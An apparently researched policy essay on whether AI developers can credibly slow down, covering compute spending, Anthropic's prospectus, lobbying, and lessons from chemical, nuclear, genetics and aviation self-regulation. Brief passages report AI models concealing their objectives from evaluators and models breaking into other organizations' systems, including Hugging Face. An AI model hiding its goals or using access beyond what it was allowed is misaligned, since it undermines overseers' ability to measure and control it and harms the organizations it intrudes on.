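The usual objection to an American slowdown is that China would catch up. Amodei answers that the United States can slow its own companies and China at the same time. He would block exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese developers from renting American computing power remotely, and protect model weights and research secrets. He would also crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Mowshowitz agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

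The AI Futures Project thinks a domestic law could not slow AI development for long enough. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If the lead were one year, for example, American companies could slow down by a total of about one year before China caught up. Export controls could lengthen the lead, but probably not to a decade.

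The dispute depends mainly on how long the safety work will take. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Lifland and his colleagues do not think that is long enough for researchers to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI's help. A well-enforced American law might be enough if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, it would provide useful time and still leave most of the problem unsolved.

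The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. Amodei rejects a pause, in part because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

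A pause would help show that the United States was serious about restraint, because it would lose part of its lead before it knew how China would respond. But China might still treat the pause as a chance to catch up. A treaty would need inspections, since either country could train a model in a data center that the other did not know about.

Amodei supports talks with China as the third step of his September plan, but he stresses that compliance would be hard to verify. The two governments have taken one small step. Around the time of a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House announced measures to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help after an accident like the Hugging Face attack, but it doesn't require either country to slow AI development.

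## Spending, fundraising and lobbying

In the autumn of 2026, several AI executives called for slower development while their companies were buying more computing power than ever. Spending is a useful check on such statements because companies order chips and data centers years ahead. The orders show how much AI a company expects to build and sell in those years. A company that privately expected a long slowdown would have little reason to place them.

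### Capital spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend at least $720 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
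| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (an estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Only Microsoft lowered its forecast between July and October, and it did so because suppliers delivered capacity late. Amazon told investors it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet also expects a large increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four could spend $1 trillion that year unless companies seriously pace AI.

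These figures are weak evidence of how soon the next frontier model will arrive. About 65% of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter went to its cloud business, which serves many customers who do not train AI. Running existing models for a growing number of users also requires many chips.

Investors may slow the spending before safety concerns do. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell 70% in a year to about $62 billion. Alphabet lost almost $500 billion in market value after its third-quarter results showed slower growth in advertising, according to the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). If shareholders made Alphabet build fewer data centers, AI might advance more slowly, but a cut made for financial reasons would not count as restraint.

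### Contracts that make stopping expensive

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in signed contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic, including some maximum amounts that the companies may never use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own total reached $900.9 billion in November, with payments running to 2045. That total is higher because it covers purchases and leases of every kind.

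OpenAI's plans are harder to determine. It told investors in February that its computing would cost about $600 billion, but the figure in a July presentation was $856 billion (Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). An analyst at the research firm Bernstein estimated that OpenAI's disclosed contracts would lead to $614 billion of spending by 2030, or less if data centers open late (Yang (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). In early November, weeks after its second training pause, OpenAI announced further data center commitments (Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*).

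Signing such contracts in advance makes it more expensive for a developer to stop. Suppose a developer can rent chips for $10 billion and earn $14 billion with them. If it stops before signing, it gives up $4 billion in profit. Once it has signed, it owes the rent whether or not it stops, so stopping loses it the full $14 billion in revenue, three and a half times as much, even though the danger may be the same.

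Anthropic has committed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for much of its computing, whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it (Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It can leave these contracts if a supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it. The exits that AIStockWire lists do not include a decision that AI has become too dangerous. OpenAI has not disclosed cancellation terms for most of its contracts, so outsiders can't tell which company could stop more cheaply.

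Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If revenue stopped growing, it would total $68 billion a year, slightly less than Anthropic owes. After that year, its obligations average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet them, but many of its customers can leave at short notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

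Anthropic's $131 billion in cash would still cover nearly two years of these payments at the first year's rate, not counting its other costs. Amodei has also said that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it expects, which leaves some room for growth to fall short of expectations.

The contracts discourage a halt in sales more than a halt in training, because a company that stops training can use those chips to serve customers. But Anthropic would need many more customers to use all of them. In the first half of 2026, it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models and $2.4 billion to serve existing ones.

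Other companies also have a stake in this growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that Google and the chip designer Broadcom have agreed to absorb some of the losses if Anthropic or its data center partner Fluidstack stops paying, which makes the debt cheaper. Nvidia has proposed a guarantee for an OpenAI site in Ohio, although it cut the initial amount from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*). A long pause by Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore hurt its suppliers, including Google, a direct competitor of Anthropic.

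A contract of this kind works like a tied-hands signal that the company will move fast. Rivals who can see it have less reason to believe a promise to slow down, which matters most if the race is an assurance game. Still, a company that places a large order may be sincere in its warnings, because safety research and monitoring also take computing power. A cautious company might buy as many chips as a reckless one and use them differently.

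### How much goes to safety

The best way to tell the two apart would be to compare the share of staff and computing power that each company devotes to safety, but none of the seven appears to publish this regularly in a comparable form. The available figures measure different things. OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by 2023, but broke the promise. Its newer 20% figure is an estimate of how much monitoring adds to the computing power that certain models use. If those models used 40% of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would add only 8% to the total.

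In November, Anthropic moved more than 100 people to safety and security work, equal to about 2% of the staff it had on LinkedIn in July. This figure does not show how many people do that work in total.

The lack of a clear definition of safety spending is a bigger problem than the missing data. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and also easier to sell. Security staff protect the public from thieves who might misuse a model, but they also protect a valuable company asset. A developer could double its reported safety spending by relabeling such work, so the percentage it reported would mean little until an outside evaluator applied the same definition to every company.

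### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's prospectus devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company warned that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, which may reduce its ability to measure how well they are aligned. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, people who never bought Anthropic's shares would bear much of the loss.

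The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Length is a poor measure of concern, though, since the risk section for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, runs to 50,400 words. Lawyers add warnings to a prospectus because investors find it harder to sue over a danger that the company disclosed, so Anthropic gives up little by including even a frightening warning.

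Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as having AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Amodei wants the industry to pace this same process. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and that, apart from embedded evaluators, it offered to pace development only if the whole industry did.

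The two messages are compatible if Amodei wants everyone to slow down but intends to keep up until they do. But a month later, Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for others to slow down, so it was slightly more cautious than it had led investors to expect. The risk of lawsuits gives companies a reason to promise investors less restraint than they may practice.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has hurt the company more than any warning has. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War, the Pentagon's new name, designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Outsiders can verify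 this sacrifice better than most, and Anthropic kept to its position after the government retaliated. However, the dispute concerns how customers use AI, and it did not slow development.

### OpenAI's postponed share sale

Altman gave a safety reason for keeping OpenAI off the stock market. Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that on September 11 Altman called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" and ruled out doing so in 2026. He argued that OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. According to Basu, Altman said later that month that the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", while it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

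OpenAI's delay probably began with concerns about the market rather than safety, though safety may have strengthened a decision the company was already close to making. The New York Times reported in June, weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, that the company was leaning toward waiting until 2027. A major consideration then was SpaceX's share sale, which raised $85 billion before the stock fell sharply. Markets were also unsettled.

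It is also unclear whether OpenAI gave anything up. Postponing a sale slows development only if the company runs short of money. Private investors want a return too, and OpenAI would soon have to please investors again, because $30 billion would last about seven months at the rate of its second-quarter operating loss of $12.3 billion. Altman is right that public shareholders can add pressure, but they did not prevent Anthropic's November delay.

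### Positions on state and federal laws

Companies also spend money to influence the rules they will have to follow. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to have safety plans and a way to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025, he signed the milder SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. That year, Congress considered barring states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1.

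| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Overriding state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Did not endorse; wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count | Sought relief for companies that cooperate with the federal government |
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then said benefits likely outweighed costs | Endorsed | Opposed the ten-year ban; its 2026 draft would override some laws |
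| Google | Opposed | No endorsement identified | Supported for frontier AI |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step after it became law | Lobbyists backed the ten-year ban |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Trade groups opposed | No endorsement identified | Lobbyists backed the ten-year ban |
| xAI | Musk supported | None identified | None identified |

In June 2025, the Financial Times reported the lobbying for the ten-year ban. Opposing a state law does not show that a company is reckless, since 50 sets of rules could be a burden. But a company that says it prefers federal rules should support binding ones. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that a federal agency should license powerful models. OpenAI then opposed SB 1047, partly because it wanted the federal government to regulate instead, and in March 2025 it proposed a voluntary federal partnership that would shield participants from state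 laws. If OpenAI had succeeded both times, it would have faced few binding safety rules in the United States.

Supporting a rule can serve a company's interests too. David Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it wanted rules to burden its competitors. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weak evidence for this, because the law's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares most startups. It is also weak evidence that Anthropic sacrificed anything, because the company already published a safety policy. Musk backed SB 1047 when xAI was well behind the leaders, and a year later xAI released Grok 4 without a system card.

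Anthropic's private lobbying was milder than its public statements. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required evaluators to have a license, and it would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic said it would rewrite the bill's wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

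Six weeks later, Amodei publicly proposed licensed evaluators, a lower bar for blocking a model and freedom for states to go further in most areas. The first draft may have been a compromise meant to attract Republican votes, or critics may have persuaded the company to change its position. Either way, outsiders learned more about what Anthropic would accept from a leak than from its essays.

### Political funds

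AI executives and companies backed opposing groups before the 2026 midterm elections. These were the main sums known by February, so the final totals were probably higher.

| Group | Money | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million raised in 2025, from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman | A single, light national framework in place of state laws |
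| Meta's political groups | $65 million from Meta | State candidates friendly to the AI industry |
| Public First Action | $20 million from Anthropic | Candidates who support AI safeguards |

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. After the elections, the newsletter Transformer judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups had done well.

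The donations show which rules the donors want, but they are too small to be costly signals. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns the equivalent of its $20 million donation in less than three hours, and Meta's $65 million is about 0.05% of its capital spending for the year.

Brockman's position is the hardest to interpret. He and his wife personally gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2025. But he also signed the White House Accord and, with Altman, proposed shared limits on capability. He may want national limits and object only to laws that differ from state to state. If Congress takes up a bill with binding limits in 2027, the group he helped fund will have to support or oppose it.

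## Self-regulation in earlier industries

Companies that lobby against binding rules often say they can police themselves. AI companies have not tried for long enough to show whether they can, but other industries have made the same claim, and researchers have had decades to measure some of the results.

### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster also hurt Union Carbide's competitors. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989, the industry's main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt.

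The program had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member for ignoring the codes, but never did so in the program's first decade.

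The quotation comes from *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), in which King and Lenox tested whether the program worked. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, weighted emissions by toxicity and compared members with other chemical companies. After the program began, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members probably did become cleaner, but no faster than non-members.

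It is less certain that membership made companies worse. In one comparison, members improved about 0.11 standard deviations a year more slowly than non-members, a small but statistically significant gap. The gap was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, partly because that method estimates the effect only from the few companies that joined or left during the study.

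Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Companies choose whether to join the program, so members may differ from non-members in other ways. The researchers addressed this partly by looking at a company's other plants. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join. That would bring Dow's Louisiana plant into the program too, without otherwise changing how much it polluted.

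They found that plants in the program polluted 15.9% more than equivalent plants outside it. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so membership offset more than three years of typical reductions. The exact figure is uncertain, since an earlier draft by the same economists, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and found an increase of 7–9% in air pollution per employee, and only in some versions of the analysis. But neither study found that the program reduced pollution.

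Members could do worse than non-members because membership protected them from scrutiny. King and Lenox found that companies that polluted heavily for their size and sector were more likely to join, perhaps because they had the most to gain from the program's reputation. Outsiders could see whether a company was a member but not how much effort it made, so members could do less while activists and regulators concentrated on non-members. The White House Accord could have a similar effect, since a careless developer can cite its signature as easily as a careful one can.

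Responsible Care did better on accidents than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents. The results for accidents and pollution may differ because an explosion destroys the company's own property and makes the news, while routine pollution mostly harms other people and attracts little notice. If so, AI companies may police themselves better against embarrassing security failures than against dangers that build up slowly as they compete.

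### Outside auditors for Responsible Care

The trade association said it had fixed the program's main weakness. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes its reply to Lenox's findings, in which it said it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security program with outside verification. Certification by outside auditors became mandatory in 2005. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the program.

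Later studies have not found that the auditors made a difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Certification may have had a benefit too small for these studies to detect.

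One likely explanation is that the auditors were checking management systems. A company can have good procedures for managing pollution and still pollute a lot, just as an AI developer can follow a safety policy that requires little. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for similar companies outside the program, it is hard to tell whether the program caused the cut.

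### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry built a much stricter system. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. A presidential commission called for tougher regulation and told the industry to police itself. By December, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The national commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, and its 2011 report explains how the system worked.

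INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people studied the plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks on site. About a third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry but could not come from the utility under inspection. These visiting peers knew what a well-run plant looked like and took good ideas back to their own employers. INPO paid its own staff about as much as the industry did, so it could hire people who understood the plants at least as well as their operators.

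INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president met the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site had received a 4 had to explain it to the others immediately.

Poor grades also cost money. The utilities jointly owned an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covered damage to their plants and losses from interruptions. It looked at INPO's grades and charged safer plants less. It also required its customers to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight, so a utility that quit INPO would have risked losing its insurance.

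The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that inspects plants and can close them, backed this system. King and Lenox quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO kept its grades confidential, but it met the NRC four times a year and reported serious problems at particular plants.

The system produced some restraint. During its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much less common across the industry.

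It is unclear how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every US nuclear utility joined, so researchers had no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC was supervising the same plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticized some inspections as too lenient and asked whether a body that depends on industry funding can be impartial. James Ellis, who ran INPO for several years, described self-regulation in a presentation as "not perfect and not sufficient".

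### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

INPO's most famous success also shows how much it needed the NRC. In December 1984, INPO inspectors found that performance was declining at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. A year later they gave it the lowest grade. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the utility's chief executive and met him privately, but the company was defensive and many of the problems persisted. The plant kept operating for more than a year after receiving that grade.

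On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. NRC investigators had confirmed that operators sometimes slept on duty or left the control room area unattended, according to Stello's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988). Witnesses also told the company about video games and rubber-band fights in the control room.

The oil spill commission's report says that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but Pate wrote in a January 1988 letter that General Electric engineers working at the plant had reported the operators to the NRC after the utility's managers failed to fix the problem. The letter survives because the utility's president, Austin (1988), forwarded it to the agency. Pate had every reason to claim credit for INPO, so his account is probably more reliable.

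INPO had far more influence once the plant was closed. Pate told the utility's board that top management was at fault, and he asked the company to share his letter with its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC. Austin forwarded the letter on January 29 and resigned five days later, according to a chronology by the campaign group TMIA. In March, the utility announced a new president and said its chief executive would retire in April, as the NRC's *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence* (1988) recorded. It also hired an executive from another utility to run its nuclear plants.

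Peer pressure had failed for more than two years before it worked, at a time when the utility was losing money on a closed plant and needed the NRC's permission to reopen it. The NRC acted only because people inside the plant had told it what was happening. An AI developer might ignore its peers and evaluators just as easily unless someone with legal power listens to them.

### The pause in genetic engineering

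Geneticists paused a line of research before it had hurt anyone. In July 1974, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They feared that researchers might, for example, create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from cancer-causing viruses. Several of the signers worked in the field, so the pause would delay their own research too.

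No law enforced the moratorium, which lasted about seven months, but scientists appear to have respected it. In February 1975, roughly 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the danger, and that a few experiments should still wait.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in 1976. Committees at universities checked that researchers followed them, and a scientist who broke the rules could lose federal grants. The guidelines did not bind private companies that took no NIH money. Congress considered bills to cover everyone but passed none, and the NIH eventually set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing companies' projects. Some local governments went further, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, which made the guidelines compulsory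 for all laboratories in the city in 1977.

In 1978, several teams were racing to make bacteria produce human insulin. A Harvard team took its work with human DNA to a high-security laboratory in England to comply with the NIH guidelines, and contamination ruined the experiment. Genentech, a company founded two years earlier, worked with partners who built the gene from chemicals, a method that faced lighter restrictions, and its team won. Genentech said it followed the guidelines, but it benefited from rules written for a different technique. A limit on pretraining could similarly favor AI developers that rely on reinforcement learning.

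The recombinant DNA moratorium is the most encouraging precedent for a voluntary AI pause, but its conditions were unusually favorable. Few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders knew one another, most depended on public grants, and none had a product to sell. AI developers are also few and their leaders also know one another, but they already have customers and use private money, so funding agencies don't have comparable influence over them.

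Asilomar cannot show how much harm a pause prevents, because the experiments turned out to be safer than many people had feared. The NIH soon began relaxing its rules, and the scientists who had waited seven months lost little by overestimating the danger.

### Facial recognition and disinformation

Some of today's AI companies have already made promises about an earlier kind of AI, facial recognition. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three technology companies limited their facial recognition business within a four-day span. Critics had warned for years that the software misidentified dark-skinned people more often and could lead to wrongful arrests.

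| Company | Promise in June 2020 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Stop offering general-purpose facial recognition | Took a British contract in 2023 for a police and immigration system that included face matching |
| Amazon | Bar police from using its software for one year | Extended the ban indefinitely in 2021 |
| Microsoft | Not sell to US police departments until a national law existed | Added a similar ban for its OpenAI-based cloud service in 2024 |

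Neither Amazon nor Microsoft appears to have formally ended its ban, so these promises have lasted longer than many in generative AI. IBM said its British contract, worth roughly £55 million, was consistent with its promise because the system was not for mass surveillance. Amazon's ban also had limits. In 2024, a Justice Department document listed an FBI project that used the same Amazon software, though Amazon denied having relaxed its policy.

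The promises probably lasted because police departments were a tiny part of these companies' business and keeping the promises avoided bad publicity. Specialists such as Clearview AI and NEC continued to sell to the police, so the three companies' restraint did not stop police forces from using the technology. No inspector checked whether the companies kept to their bans, and breaking them carried no penalty beyond embarrassment.

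The European Commission monitored the European Union's code on disinformation from the start. Facebook, Google and Twitter signed the code in 2018 and promised, among other things, to cut off advertising money to sites that spread falsehoods. They reported on their own progress, and the Commission could criticize a bad report but could not fine anyone for it. A stronger version of the code, with more detailed reporting, followed in June 2022.

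Elon Musk bought Twitter that October and withdrew it from the code seven months later, which carried no penalty. But in August 2023 an EU law, the Digital Services Act, began to apply to the largest platforms, whether or not they had signed the code. In December 2025, the Commission used the law to fine the company, by then called X, €120 million for misleading users with its blue check marks and for failing to give outsiders proper access to advertising records and data. The fine showed that the Commission could still penalize a company that had left the voluntary code, although it was not a punishment for leaving and the violations were not about false posts as such.

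The EU now has a similar arrangement for AI. Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. In 2025, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, but both remain subject to the Act.

### What the successful cases had

King emphasizes that effective programs rely on an outside threat to discipline members and on impartial checks of whether they comply. Self-regulation in earlier industries also depended on competitors having a reason to care about one another's failures and on penalties that hurt violators.

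| Case | Did one firm's failure hurt the others? | Who checked | Penalty | Regulator ready to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before outside audits | Yes | The companies themselves | Expulsion, never used | Not to enforce the codes |
| Nuclear power | Yes, severely | Peers and permanent inspectors | Higher premiums, lost jobs, closure | Yes |
| Genetics | Yes, among scientists | Colleagues, then university committees | Loss of grants | Only over grant holders |
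| Facial recognition | Somewhat | Nobody | Bad publicity | No |
| EU disinformation code | Somewhat | Mostly the companies | None for leaving | Only after the new law |
| Generative AI, late 2026 | Somewhat | Embedded evaluators at two companies | Few and untested | Partly |

The table has too few cases to prove that these conditions cause success, and nuclear power differs from the other cases in many ways. Still, Responsible Care is good evidence that a shared reputation is not enough. That reputation gave chemical companies a reason to start the program, but each company could benefit while leaving the hard work to the others. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists this free riding among the main obstacles to self-regulation.

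AI companies only partly share a reputation. After models from several developers broke into other organizations' systems in 2026, officials in Washington and Brussels turned their attention to both OpenAI and Anthropic. But a customer who loses confidence in one can move to the other, and Amodei's race to the top depends on customers being able to do this. INPO depended on utilities expecting to suffer for the worst plant's mistakes, which gave them a reason to help it improve. An AI company that benefits when a competitor looks unsafe has less reason to help that competitor.

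AI has made the most progress on inspection, through embedded evaluators. Copying INPO exactly would be difficult, because its teams included engineers from other utilities, and Google would be very unlikely to let OpenAI's researchers spend two weeks studying its next model. The oil spill commission saw the same obstacle in offshore drilling, where companies worried about exposing trade secrets and about antitrust claims. Using evaluators from independent organizations reduces the concern about trade secrets, though they may know less about building frontier models than a competitor's staff would.

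Inspections would also have to be much more frequent than at nuclear plants, which use a few well-known designs and stay in the same place for decades. If an AI developer releases a flagship model every eight weeks, it will release about 13 between inspections held two years apart. Evaluators based inside the company suit this pace better than visiting teams.

A bigger gap between the nuclear and AI industries is in penalties. An AI insurer could charge careful developers less, but it might be unable to cover a catastrophe, as Anthropic has warned. The nuclear insurer had an easier job because it insured the utilities' own losses, and federal law limited their liability to the public. A serious nuclear accident usually ruins the owner's reactor, but an AI model could cause enormous damage elsewhere without damaging its developer's data centers, so insuring developers against their own losses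 would do much less to encourage caution.

### Regulators and rivals

The oil industry shows what can happen when the same group writes safety standards and lobbies against regulation. The American Petroleum Institute drafted many of the standards that the US government adopted for offshore drilling. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that these standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could already meet. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in US waters as in European ones, even though many of the same companies operated in both. Different rules and safety cultures probably explain much of the gap.

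The commission therefore recommended a safety institute independent of the lobby. In 2011, the American Petroleum Institute instead set up a safety institute within its own organization. The standards that the White House Accord's signatories plan to set could be just as easy to meet unless someone outside the industry helps set them.

Banking shows the danger of removing the regulator altogether. In 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission began letting the biggest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. Banks such as Bear Stearns badly underestimated the risk of a fall in house prices, and in 2008 the agency's chairman called the program "fundamentally flawed" and ended it.

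The US government showed in June 2026 that it can act quickly on AI, but the export controls it used against Anthropic were not designed for supervising AI safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, had permanent inspectors, detailed rules and the power to suspend licenses. AI developers are much less able than nuclear operators were to predict what would make the government intervene, so the threat of intervention gives them less guidance about how to behave. The European Commission has clearer powers but has only begun to use them.

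The comparison with nuclear power fails most seriously on competition. When the utilities founded INPO, most of them were regional monopolies whose prices state regulators approved. A utility could lend its best engineer to another or close a plant for repairs without expecting to lose customers. INPO survived after many nuclear plants began to compete in wholesale electricity markets, but electricity from an old reactor is as useful as electricity from a new one. An AI developer, by contrast, can lose customers within weeks if a rival's model is better.

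Aviation is a closer match in this respect, since airlines and aircraft makers compete fiercely. In the 1950s, American commercial aviation had 14 or 15 major accidents a year. By 1991 it had about four or five, although flights had increased at least tenfold. Safety helped expand the whole market, because most Americans in the 1950s were unwilling to fly. The government also had to certify every new type of aircraft, so a manufacturer could not gain by skipping certification.

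Even this system weakened under competitive pressure. The Federal Aviation Administration relied on engineers at companies such as Boeing to approve technical work on its behalf, which the oil spill commission praised in 2011 as a good way to share expertise. In 2018 and 2019, two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators blamed pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, among other causes, and found that the agency had delegated too much of its oversight to Boeing. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft after the crashes. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States, far longer than any time Boeing could have saved by hurrying.
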